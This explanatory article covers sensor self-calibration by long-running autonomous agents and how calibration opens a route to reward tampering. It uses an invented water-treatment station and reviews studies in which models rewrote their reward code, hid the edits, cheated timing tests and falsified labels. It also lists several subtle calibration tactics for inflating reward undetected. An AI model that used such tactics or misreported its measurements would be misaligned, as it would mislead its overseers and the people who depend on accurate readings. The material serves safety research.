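# Sensor self-calibration by autonomous agents and the risk of reward tampering

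## Why a long-lived agent must calibrate its sensors, and why that affects its reward

Sensor self-calibration means that a machine corrects errors in its own measuring instruments. Instruments change as they age, and a machine on the seabed or at an unstaffed plant cannot wait for a technician each time one goes wrong. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that chooses its actions to maximize a number called reward. If that reward depends on the sensors the agent calibrates, calibration is no longer a purely technical matter, because every correction to a sensor also changes the reward, and some corrections yield more reward than others.

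AI safety researchers use the term reward tampering for an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its reward. An agent that must run for decades without human contact cannot be kept away from that process altogether, because its sensors need correcting and nobody else is there to do it.

### Readings, errors and drift

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as the amount of oxygen dissolved in a river, into a number, the reading. Barcelo-Ordinas, Doudou and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks*, write the relation for the simplest kind of sensor as

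y = β₀ + β₁x + ε

where x is the true value and y the reading. The offset, β₀, is a constant added to every reading. The gain, β₁, is the factor that multiplies the true value. The last term, ε, is noise: random error, which averages out over many readings. Errors of offset and gain do not average out, and a single check can confuse them. A sensor with an offset of 1 and a gain of 1 shows 11 when the true value is 10, and so does a sensor with an offset of 0 and a gain of 1.1. At a true value of 4, the first shows 5 and the second 4.4.

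Calibration means estimating these errors by comparing the sensor's readings with a known reference, such as a solution of certified strength or a better instrument, and adjusting later readings accordingly. Each change to the stored offset or gain is one correction. The sensor's true offset and gain change slowly, which engineers call drift, so one careful calibration in the factory doesn't last for the life of the sensor.

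River monitoring shows how much work calibration takes. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) runs continuous water-quality monitors, and its guidelines separate two sources of error. One is fouling, the buildup of algae, silt and chemical deposits on the sensor. The other is a shift in the response of the sensor even when it is clean. To measure fouling, a technician records the reading in the stream, cleans the sensor, puts it back and reads again; the difference is the fouling error. The technician then tests the sensor in standard solutions of known value, two that bracket the expected range and a third close to the value of the stream. The USGS uses "calibration drift" only for the error found in this second test, but fouling is also drift in the broad sense, because it slowly changes the relation between reading and quantity. A second meter stays in the water throughout the visit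 because the river itself may change.

A dissolved-oxygen sensor that is off by more than 0.3 milligrams per litre (mg/L) needs recalibration under these rules. In warm, nutrient-rich water, the technician may have to come every third day, which would mean about 3,650 visits over 30 years.

Temperature and age also make sensors less accurate. Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues describe ozone sensors whose output depends on temperature and humidity as well as ozone, so a calibration from one site can give large errors at another. They also cite a data sheet that lists a gain drift of up to 5 per cent a year for an electrochemical sensor. A sensor that lost gain at that maximum rate for 30 years would keep about a fifth of its original response.

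In orbit, sunlight is the likely cause of sensor degradation. MODIS, a NASA imaging instrument on the satellites Terra and Aqua, uses a scanning mirror to view the Earth. *Assessment of the MODIS Scan Mirror On-Orbit Response Changes* (Twedt, Angal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the mirror's reflectivity fell by about a factor of two at the shortest wavelengths over more than two decades. A note by NASA's calibration team, *Degradation RSB Bands 1 19 plus 26*, gives the usual explanation that a thin film settles on the optics and ultraviolet light alters it chemically. In the first year, the mirror and the optics behind it degraded by 7 to 8 per cent in the worst band. The solar diffuser, a panel that reflects sunlight into the instrument as a reference, also darkened by about 2.5 per cent near the same wavelength.

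Calibration can also go wrong when nobody intends to deceive. In March 2022 an electronic reset on Terra reversed a tiny bias, less than one digital count, between the signals from the two sides of the mirror. This hardly affected bright scenes, but it distorted the fainter views of the solar diffuser. The processing for the affected bands had no offset term, so it treated the error as a change of gain and applied it to every scene. In one band, a Libyan desert site used as a fixed target then showed a false 1 per cent step between the two mirror sides. Twedt and colleagues removed it with a scaling factor.

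Pressure gauges on the seafloor drift by a few hectopascals a year or more, according to *Long-term sensor drift of pressure gauges characterized by a pressure balance*. That is equivalent to a few centimetres of water, which matters a good deal when measuring whether the seabed is rising. Dobashi, Wilcock and colleagues (2026) compared self-calibrating gauges in *Evaluation of Self-Calibrating Pressure Gauges for Seafloor Geodesy* and found that all the designs could reduce drift to below 1.0 centimetre a year.

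Uncorrected sensor drift can look like a real change in the world. Since 2015, a growing number of salinity sensors on Argo floats, the robots that sample the world's oceans, have drifted towards readings that are too salty. Eos' *Are Rogue Argo Floats Skewing Ocean Salinity Data Products* reports that, as a result, most of the ocean data products Liu and colleagues examined in 2024 showed an unrealistic rise in global mean salinity. That rise was equivalent to a fall in sea level of about 1 millimetre a year. Quality-control markers had already flagged the bad data, but the products still included it.

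### Observed reward, intended reward and tampering

Unlike these instruments, a reinforcement learning agent can gain or lose by its readings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers have in mind. The two agree in a well-built system, but the agent optimises the observed reward, and it can raise that reward either by doing the task or by interfering with the machinery that produces it.

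The second route is reward tampering, which takes two forms. An agent may alter the reward function itself, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, or it may leave that program alone and falsify its inputs, which is called input tampering. Some writers call both forms wireheading, an older and looser term. Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward tampering from gaming a badly written reward function, where the agent exploits a loophole while the reward process works as built.

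*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so closes its eyes. More generally, even an abstract reward "must be computed somewhere, such as a sensor or a set of transistors", and an agent that can act widely enough in the world can reach that place. The paper adds that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward is not inclined to stop using it, and that designers of the simple systems of the time could usually catch and fix such faults during development. An agent that operates alone for 30 years has no designer at hand to fix them.

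The cleaning robot's designers can simply forbid it to cover its camera, because it has no good reason to do so. An agent that looks after its own sensors, however, has to change a sensor's stored offset when the sensor drifts.

### The water-treatment station

A small example makes the difference concrete. An agent runs a water-treatment station for 30 years without human contact. The true pollution x in the treated water is 4 mg/L throughout. One sensor measures it, with the reading

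y = x + b + noise

so the gain stays at 1 and the only lasting error is the offset b. Fouling raises b from zero by 0.1 mg/L a year, which is gentle: the sensor would take three years to reach the limit that the USGS sets for dissolved oxygen. The agent keeps a stored offset c in memory and uses y − c as its estimate of the pollution. Every day it receives a reward of 10 minus that estimate. Its designers care about the water, so the intended reward is 10 minus the true pollution, or 6, from the first day to the last.

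Suppose first that the agent is not allowed to calibrate its sensor. After 30 years, b has reached 3 and the sensor reads 7. The stored offset is still zero, so the agent's estimate is also 7. Its daily reward has fallen to 3, although the water has not changed. More seriously, the agent will waste chemicals by treating the water for 7 mg/L of pollution.

Now suppose the agent can store any offset. If it stores 7, the estimate drops to 0 and the reward rises to 10, but the water still contains 4 mg/L of pollution. Assume the software keeps the estimate from going below zero, since a larger offset would otherwise give negative pollution. The correct offset is 3, which gives an estimate of 4 mg/L.

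| After 30 years | Stored offset | Estimated pollution | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Honest calibration | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Free calibration, used to maximise reward | 7 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Without noise, the observed reward is 10 − x − b + c and the intended reward is 10 − x. They differ by c − b, so they match only when the stored offset c equals the true offset b. But the observed reward rises by 1 for every unit the agent adds to c from 0 to 7, even past c = 3, where honest correction ends and input tampering begins.

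The direction of a correction therefore doesn't reveal whether an agent is tampering. The honest agent and the tampering agent both raise their offsets, and their rewards rise by 3 and 7 respectively. Anyone who knew b could tell the two apart, but if b were known, calibration would be unnecessary. If the fouling had lowered the reading instead, honest corrections would reduce the agent's reward, and it could keep a higher reward by leaving the sensor uncorrected.

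### AI agents that already calibrate instruments

The station is invented, but AI agents now calibrate real laboratory equipment, and they have made the most progress with quantum computers. A quantum processor's settings drift, and a large processor has far too many settings for people to watch.

In *Vibe Calibration*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent calibrate a processor with 112 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The agent calibrated 108 of them in 4.7 hours, and people intervened only to reconnect some cables. The researchers estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours. The agent could read the device's stored parameters, but it could change a value only after the measurement behind it had passed preset criteria, including an R² above 0.9 (R² measures how closely a fitted curve follows the data). Each step left an audit record.

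Criteria like these guard against bad fits but not against bad settings. The agent's fits were valid, but the median time a qubit kept its phase was 7.9 microseconds with the agent's calibration, compared with 14.4 with the expert's. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent's failure to fine-tune one setting, the magnetic flux through each qubit. The run was also a single start-up calibration, and no reward depended on the readings. Xu and colleagues leave tracking drift over time as a future extension.

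A system from Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind is more like the station. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Sivak, Morvan and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning agent that continuously adjusted a Willow quantum processor to counteract drift. The processor constantly runs checks that flag errors in its qubits, and the agent earned more reward when the checks flagged fewer errors. The agent could change the amplitude, frequency and phase of control pulses, the tuning of the couplers between qubits, and the filters that compensate for distortion in the control lines. It adjusted 924 parameters in the drift experiment and 2,657 in the largest experiment.

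A count of flagged errors can fall because there are fewer errors or because the checks miss more of them, and some of the filters the agent controls also act on the qubit readout. The experimenters therefore separately measured how often the processor corrupted the information it was supposed to protect, to rule out what they call "hindered detection capability". That rate had also fallen, by 24 per cent on average compared with fixed settings, and was 2.4 times as stable, so the improvement was real. But they could make this check because they had prepared the protected information themselves. During a real computation its state is generally unknown, which is one reason they give for not using the corruption rate as the reward.

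In one case the agent works on the sensing part itself. A scanning tunnelling microscope maps a surface with an extremely fine metal tip, and a worn or contaminated tip gives bad images. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes language-model agents that recondition the tip. A human operator lists the instrument functions the agent can use, and software checks each call against that list before it reaches the microscope. At first the agent had to ask permission to act, but later the operator let it work more independently.

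Other laboratory agents run experiments without calibrating anything, and their designers limit what they can do in different ways. In *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (2026), where agents operate a magnetic microscope, a fixed configuration limits the values, step sizes, waiting times and pulse durations they may set. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) may choose measurements within limits that researchers have approved, but it cannot access the instrument directly or change the limits. At the synchrotron beamline in *Lightfall* (2026), the device controllers reject unsafe commands regardless of who sends them, and a logbook records every call the agent makes. Such controllers protect people and equipment. At the station, they would stop the agent from wrecking a pump, but they would accept a stored offset of either 3 or 7.

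## How a sensor correction can raise reward without improving the world

By storing an offset of 7 instead of 3, the station's agent raised its daily reward from 6 to 10 and left the water as it was. Everitt and colleagues describe such cases with a small causal model. They write what the reward function observes at time t as

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is a parameter for how that state shows up in the observation. For a robot's camera, Θₜ might cover anything stuck to the lens. The reward function cannot see the state itself, so the reward depends on the observation.

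At the station, the state is the true pollution x. The parameter consists of the sensor's true offset b and the stored offset c, and the observation is the estimate, x + b − c plus noise. The agent's actions can therefore reach its reward along two paths:

action → pollution → estimate → reward

action → stored offset → estimate → reward

The designers want the agent to raise its reward by treating the water (the upper path), but the agent can also raise it through the lower path, which does not involve the water.

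Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would increase its observed reward. If a causal diagram has no path from the agent's actions through the parameter to its reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to change the parameter. A path shows only that the agent may have this goal, since an arrow means that one thing may affect another. The agent at the station does have it, because its reward rises with c.

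An agent that needs accurate observations to plan has some reason not to falsify them. In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent on a grid can add fake diamonds to its field of view, but the fakes then move with it. The station's agent can change c and still plan from accurate observations, because the raw reading y stays the same. It can store one offset for its reward and subtract another when it plans.

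### Why drift makes tampering hard to define

Some changes to the parameter are harmless. For example, a robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but nobody would call that tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that an agent tampers with its input when it changes the relation between state and observation beyond the "intended range of variation". The designers of a camera robot can list the changes they permit, and that list stays valid.

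The station's designers cannot do this, because the correct offset moves from 0 to 3 over 30 years. If they permit any stored offset between 0 and 3, the agent can make every honest correction, but it can also store 3 in the first year, when b is only 0.1. That lowers the estimate to 1.1 mg/L and raises the reward to 8.9. If they permit only 0 to 0.3, they prevent such large errors early on but also forbid honest correction after the third year. The permitted range would have to change with b, which nobody at the station knows.

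An agent whose sensor drifts downwards also gains reward by leaving the drift uncorrected. Read literally, the word "changes" in the definition excludes this agent because it changes nothing, although the effect on its reward is the same as if it had written a false offset.

The relation between pollution and the estimate is also not easy to inspect. A programmer can run a reward function on any input and look at the result, but testing this relation requires putting the sensor in water whose pollution is already known. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues treat false inputs separately from changes to the reward function. One remedy for such changes is current-reward-function optimisation, in which an agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now.

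### Six ways to gain from calibration

Writing a false value is the crudest way for the agent to raise its reward and the easiest to catch, because no measurement supports that value. The agent has at least five subtler ways to do it.

The agent can raise its reward by choosing when to calibrate, even if every correction is accurate. Suppose the station had two sensors, one drifting up by 0.1 mg/L a year and the other drifting down at the same rate, and computed the reward from the mean of their estimates. If the agent calibrates the first every month and the second every three years, the second will be too low by 0.15 mg/L on average, and the mean will be too low by about 0.07 mg/L. The agent gains from this error, which comes from delaying the second sensor's calibration.

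The agent can also raise its reward by choosing which reference to calibrate against. A bottle of standard solution labelled 5 mg/L may contain 5.2 because some water has evaporated, while another contains 4.8 because the chemical has decayed. A sensor with a true offset of 3 shows 8.2 in the first bottle and 7.8 in the second, so the agent calculates an offset of 3.2 or 2.8. Calibrating with the first bottle gives 0.4 more reward a day. The agent can discover this by trying both, without knowing what either bottle actually contains.

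Discarding bad comparisons is normal practice, since an air bubble or a badly mixed solution can ruin one. But suppose the agent makes ten comparisons, each with a random error of standard deviation 0.05 mg/L, and drops the two with the lowest offsets. The average of the other eight will be about 0.016 mg/L too high.

An agent that has run out of reference solution must predict its sensor's drift, so its reward depends on the drift model it uses. Suppose its checks found an offset of 0 at the start and 1 after ten years. A straight line predicts an offset of 1.5 in year 15, while a model in which fouling grows with the square of time predicts 2.25. Both models fit the two checks exactly, but the second gives 0.75 more reward.

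Finally, the agent can repeat a noisy calibration and keep the result it likes best. If each run gives the true offset plus a normally distributed error, the largest of n runs exceeds the true offset by an expected

n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

standard deviations, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ the probability of a value below z. For five runs this comes to about 1.16. With a standard deviation of 0.05 mg/L, the agent's stored offset is therefore too high by 1.16 × 0.05, or 0.058 mg/L, on average. Had it averaged the five runs, it would have had no bias at all and a standard deviation of only 0.022.

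| Calibration runs, best one kept | Expected bias in standard deviations | Expected bias in mg/L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.125 |

A bias of 0.058 mg/L stays small if the agent measures the whole offset against a reliable reference each time. It accumulates if each calibration measures only the change since the last one, for instance because the agent compares the sensor with another that it calibrated the year before. Over thirty yearly calibrations, the errors add up to 1.7 mg/L, more than half of the sensor's true drift.

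This reward-favouring bias, a tendency for corrections to raise reward by more than the true drift warrants, doesn't require any intent to deceive. An engineer might sensibly tell the agent to repeat a calibration whenever the new estimate looks alarmingly high. Repeating it can remove errors that make the water look dirty, but errors that make it look clean go unchecked. Training can also produce this habit without such an instruction. If the agent sometimes reruns a calibration after a poor result, its reward tends to be higher afterwards, so training reinforces the rerun. This can happen even if the agent has no belief about b and no concept of cheating.

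### Training models on their own grades

No published experiment appears to have tested an agent that calibrates the sensors used to compute its own reward. The evidence on such agents comes instead from reward-tampering theory, experiments on agents that control their own feedback, sensor engineering, and the regulation of measuring instruments whose owners have a financial stake in the readings.

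Among the experiments, the simplest lets a model grade its own work. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, begin with a proof that manipulation beats honest work under certain conditions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its value. They assume that

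- a manipulating action is available in every state;
- that action always gives an expected reward of 1;
- every honest action gives an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1.

An agent that manipulates at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy can earn. An agent that acts honestly now and optimally afterwards earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The first total is larger by at least 1 − r, which is positive for every γ, so the agent prefers manipulation no matter how much it values the future.

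When calibration is free, the station meets these conditions. If its rewards are divided by 10, the false offset of 7 gives 1 and honest calibration gives 0.6, so the agent loses at least 0.4 in reward on each honest day. The proof doesn't cover keeping the best of five runs, which raises the agent's reward but not to the maximum. The agent could also falsify the offset and treat the water on the same day, but once the estimate is zero, treating the water no longer raises the reward.

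Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds in each of three conditions. In Control, the reward was an external score of the model's answer. In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In Selfgrade, the model's grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompt, so a difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward, not from self-grading itself.

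The models decided whether a film review was positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised a news article in one sentence. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. In Selfgrade, inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. The models inflated their arithmetic grades too, though Mistral still got 75 per cent of its answers right. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its true score was near 0.05, compared with 0.20 in Control.

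The 0.92 figure overstates the effect of the reward. In the Honest condition, where the models had nothing to gain, they still inflated their grades for summaries by about 0.55, so the link to reward accounts for only about 0.37. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence. Part of it may also come from their external score, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and is seldom close to 1 even for a good summary. For film reviews and arithmetic, inflation in the Honest condition was near zero or negative, so the effect of the reward is easier to isolate in those tasks.

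Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive when a task is ambiguous, because honest work then seems less likely to earn reward. If so, designers should worry more about a station with poor references than one with good ones. But the experiment covers only two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and manipulation meant only writing a high number. Africa and Ting also warn that cutting the link to reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate grades to influence whether people deploy them. Decoupled approval, a training method that weakens the link between an action and the feedback on it, would not remove that motive.

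### Models that alter their own measurements

Larger models have also tampered with their own reward. In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to a copy of its own training code. Even after this training, tampering was rare. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials.

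A year later, models did similar things in ordinary tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes what o3, an OpenAI model, did when asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and disabled the synchronisation that the system needed to time it. The program therefore seemed to finish almost instantly. This is close to input tampering, because the timing rule stayed the same but its inputs were false.

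METR, which tests AI models, found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on one broad set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second set, which included one task where o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder. An agent that maintains its own sensors would also see how they affect its reward.

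Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints METR's figures for one task, with 20 runs for each prompt. The model planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs both with the original prompt and when told not to cheat. When told to use only methods the designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 95 per cent, which is only three more runs out of 20. Misunderstanding what people wanted does not explain the cheating. After the model had planned the trick with the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

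Models also find such openings when nothing suggests they are being scored. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the prompt didn't mention evaluation or monitoring, and agents came across exploitable files and scripts while working on their tasks. According to Rogero, 72 per cent of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An agent could similarly justify a sixth calibration run as extra care.

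In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents built on two open models, TinyLlama and Qwen, to improve a machine-learning program, and let them edit the code that measured its success. The agents changed that code in half of the runs, though nobody told them to tamper. When Atinafu and Cohen scored the work with a clean copy of the code kept outside the agents' reach, successful tampering fell to zero, and the median run took 25 to 31 per cent longer. The rate of one half pools equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, so one design may have edited the code every time and the other never.

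The clean copy works because the correct scoring code never changes. A copy of the station's first calibration would be wrong within a few years. The station's designers would have to keep a way to remeasure the offset, which is much harder than keeping a file.

The closest parallel to self-calibration is an agent whose job includes editing its own measuring equipment. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines systems that repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the code around a language model that runs it, scores its results and decides which version to keep. Most of these edits are part of the job, as are most sensor corrections at the station, so the study looked for edits that broke a specific obligation, such as the duty to record the score the system actually computed, without trying to judge intent.

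They found tampering in all four self-improving systems, from 18 per cent of iterations in one to 85 per cent in another. A fifth system, which edits its workspace but not its harness, had a rate of 30 per cent. In the two systems with the longest runs, changes from the first ten iterations survived to the end, 80 to 100 iterations later. The best final agents carried an average of 5.2 such changes in one system and 3.5 in the other. An early false offset at the station could last in the same way if later calibrations started from it.

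An AI auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, estimated these rates. In tests with planted edits, it found 75 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the harmless changes. It has more chances to raise a false alarm when an iteration has many edits, so the highest rates may be overestimates.

Cheating also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what a model can do. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same test software. METR tried to estimate how long a software task would take a human if the model completes it half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

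More capable models don't always cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, each with one family of models as an exception, and a third with the opposite result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large drop in cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, forbidden route to the answer in the surrounding test system. Sol tried the forbidden route in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest effort, and Astra never did. Astra was also flagged less often for reward hacking in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company.

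Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested something closer to false measurement. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm wrong labels would do. However, at its highest effort, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days to test the model and doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

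Both tests also had a clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, which a well-trained model can learn to respect. Individual calibration steps have no such boundary, because the station's agent is supposed to repeat noisy measurements and reject bad comparisons. It could avoid every forbidden action and still keep only the results that raise its reward.

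## What an agent cannot learn about its sensors without a reference

The station's agent can read its sensor every day for 30 years and still not know how much of a reading is pollution and how much is offset. Each reading is y = x + b + noise. Take any number k, subtract it from the pollution and add it to the offset:

(x − k) + (b + k) + noise = x + b + noise

The reading is the same as before. Statisticians call x and b non-identifiable, because different values of them predict exactly the same data.

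Over the 30 years the reading climbs from 4 to 7 mg/L. Many histories could produce that climb, including these three:

| History | Pollution (mg/L) | Offset (mg/L) | Reading (mg/L) | Final daily reward if the agent calibrates to this history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The water gets dirtier and the sensor stays accurate | 4 to 7 | 0 throughout | 4 to 7 | 3 |
| The water stays the same and the sensor drifts | 4 throughout | 0 to 3 | 4 to 7 | 6 |
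| The water gets cleaner and the sensor drifts faster | 4 to 0 | 0 to 7 | 4 to 7 | 10 |

The middle history is the true one, but nothing in the readings favours it.

More readings don't help. They average out the noise, so the agent soon knows the sum x + b almost perfectly, but they add nothing about how the sum divides. Suppose the agent starts with independent, normally distributed beliefs about x and b, with standard deviations σₓ and σ_b of 1 mg/L each. Even if both quantities stayed fixed forever, its uncertainty about b could never fall below

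√(σₓ²σ_b² / (σₓ² + σ_b²)) = √0.5 ≈ 0.71 mg/L

Calibration software may print a single answer anyway. *Turning Multipath into Positioning Information* (2026), a paper on calibrating radio direction finders, proves that test measurements determine a set of correction coefficients only if they supply as many independent equations as there are coefficients. Ridge regularisation, a common technique, always gives a unique fit by adding a small penalty for large coefficients, but it does not restore the missing information. At the station, software that started from x = 4 and b = 0 and penalised squared changes in both equally would split the rise of 3 mg/L evenly, giving a pollution level of 5.5 mg/L and an offset of 1.5 mg/L. If it penalised changes in pollution four times as heavily, it would report 4.6 and 2.4 mg/L. The readings are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from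 the penalty.

### Adding more sensors

Now put n sensors in the same water and let their gains drift too, so that sensor i reads aᵢx + bᵢ, leaving out noise. Choose any positive number s and any k. Replace the pollution x by sx + k, each gain aᵢ by aᵢ/s, and each offset bᵢ by bᵢ − aᵢk/s. Then

(aᵢ/s)(sx + k) + bᵢ − aᵢk/s = aᵢx + bᵢ

and not one of the n readings changes. Comparing the sensors shows how each differs from the others, but the common factor s and the common shift k stay free whether there are two sensors or two thousand. Ma and Xiao (2026), in *RASC*, run into this with a grid of 256 temperature sensors. Their method therefore assumes that a few sensors, perhaps 5 per cent, still have known gains and offsets.

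Blind calibration means estimating sensor errors without known inputs. Laura Balzano and Robert Nowak set out the standard version in 2007. They assumed that the true values at the sensors obey known linear relations, which means the signals lie in a known lower-dimensional space.

For example, put three evenly spaced sensors along a channel where pollution changes in a straight line from one end to the other. The middle value must be the mean of the outer two, so x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ = 0 every day. If the right correction for sensor i is xᵢ = αᵢyᵢ + βᵢ, then

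α₁y₁ − 2α₂y₂ + α₃y₃ + (β₁ − 2β₂ + β₃) = 0

Subtracting one day's equation from another's removes the constant β terms. With enough varied days, the remaining equations determine the ratios between the gains α₁, α₂ and α₃, but not their sizes, because doubling all three leaves every equation true. Blind calibration therefore recovers gains only up to a common factor.

It recovers even less about offsets. The three β values enter only through the combination β₁ − 2β₂ + β₃. If all the gains are 1, an offset in the middle sensor alone changes this combination and can be detected. But offsets of 3, 3 and 3, or of 1, 2 and 3, leave it at zero, because each pattern is a straight line and looks just like real pollution. To recover the offsets fully, engineers must make further assumptions, such as that one sensor is correct or that the errors average to zero.

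*Reference-free Calibration in Sensor Networks* (Rajan, van Schaijk and colleagues, 2018) compared such assumptions on five carbon dioxide sensors that spent a working week side by side in an office. When the researchers used the one laboratory-calibrated sensor as the reference, the other four ended up within about 24 parts per million (ppm) of it on average. When they used the worst sensor instead, all five agreed with one another but were wrong by an average of 527 ppm. At night, when the air in the empty office should have been near the outdoor level of about 410 ppm, the sensors showed roughly 1,000 ppm. Plain blind calibration did no better, with an error of 544 ppm.

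Assuming that errors average out across the five sensors reduced the error to between 42 and 46 ppm. Rajan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the good sensors outnumbering the bad ones, which they could check because they had the laboratory calibration.

Calibrating sensors against each other still requires such an assumption. In *Distributed Blind Calibration via Output Synchronization in Lossy Sensor Networks* (Stanković, Stanković and Johansson, 2018), each sensor repeatedly adjusts its calibration to reduce its disagreement with its neighbours. Stanković and colleagues prove that the corrected gains and offsets converge to common values. These values depend partly on the sensors' starting calibrations, so they may differ from the correct gain of 1 and offset of 0. To bring them close to correct, the researchers either rely on a majority of good sensors or give extra weight to sensors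 they already trust.

### Why shared drift stays hidden

Redundant sensors are good for finding faults in individual sensors. If three sensors at the station read 7, 7 and 9.5 mg/L, the third is probably faulty. But suppose algae grow on all three and raise each reading by 0.1 mg/L a year. After 30 years, all three read 7 mg/L when the true pollution level is 4 mg/L. With gains of 1, the difference between two readings is the difference between their offsets, bᵢ − bⱼ, plus noise, so any offset they share cancels.

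Averaging doesn't help either. Suppose each offset is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation τ and an individual part with standard deviation σ. The error of the mean of n sensors then has standard deviation

√(τ² + σ²/n)

With a shared bias of τ = 1 mg/L and independent noise of σ = 0.5 mg/L, the root-mean-square error of the average is 1.12 mg/L for one sensor, 1.04 for three and 1.00 for a hundred. Similarly, the salinity sensors on some Argo floats drifted in the same direction, so averaging many floats could not cancel their shared bias.

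Methods that discard outliers also cannot detect an offset shared by every sensor. Ma and Xiao group neighbouring sensors into clusters and drop the most extreme values in each, which protects a cluster as long as no more than a fifth of its members are bad. On recordings from a real array of 256 sensors, their method removed 71 per cent of the fixed error that varied abruptly from place to place, but an offset common to all the sensors would not have changed that figure.

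Researchers who calibrate sensors without a reference usually still need one to check whether the calibration worked, and the agent at the station can't make that check. *Veli* (2025), on correcting cheap air-quality sensors, defines reference-free methods as those that use reference stations for evaluation but not for training.

### Choosing the most rewarding explanation

When several calibrations fit the data equally well, an agent must use some other criterion to choose between them, and a reward-seeking agent can pick the one that gives it the most reward. At the station, such an agent would adopt the third history in the table and report that its treatment had removed all the pollution.

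This is harder to detect than keeping the best of five calibration runs, because there are no discarded runs to find. An auditor who checked the calibration against every archived reading would find that it fits exactly as well as the honest one. If the gain is also uncertain, the agent can scale the estimated pollution down towards zero by picking a small s.

An honest agent with the same readings has no better grounds for storing 3 than 2 or 4, and will often be wrong. But unless it started with biased beliefs about the water, it has no reason to err more often in the direction that increases its reward.

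### A theorem about corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a similar result for rewards in general. In their model every state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), and a corruption function Cₛ turns it into the reward the agent observes:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

The station fits this model if the state includes the pollution and both offsets. The corruption function then adds c − b to the intended reward.

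"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's performance by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew from the start which rewards were genuine. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The paper gives the example of a household robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot might suspect the shower and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

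An agent can still fail when it tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward purely as evidence. Everitt and colleagues also studied such an agent and found cases in which its average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states and rewards run from 0 to 1. With 100 states that is 0.99. This can happen even when the number of corrupt states is capped and the environment is easy to explore. The agent comes to favour whichever observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and in these cases it finds that reward in a corrupt state.

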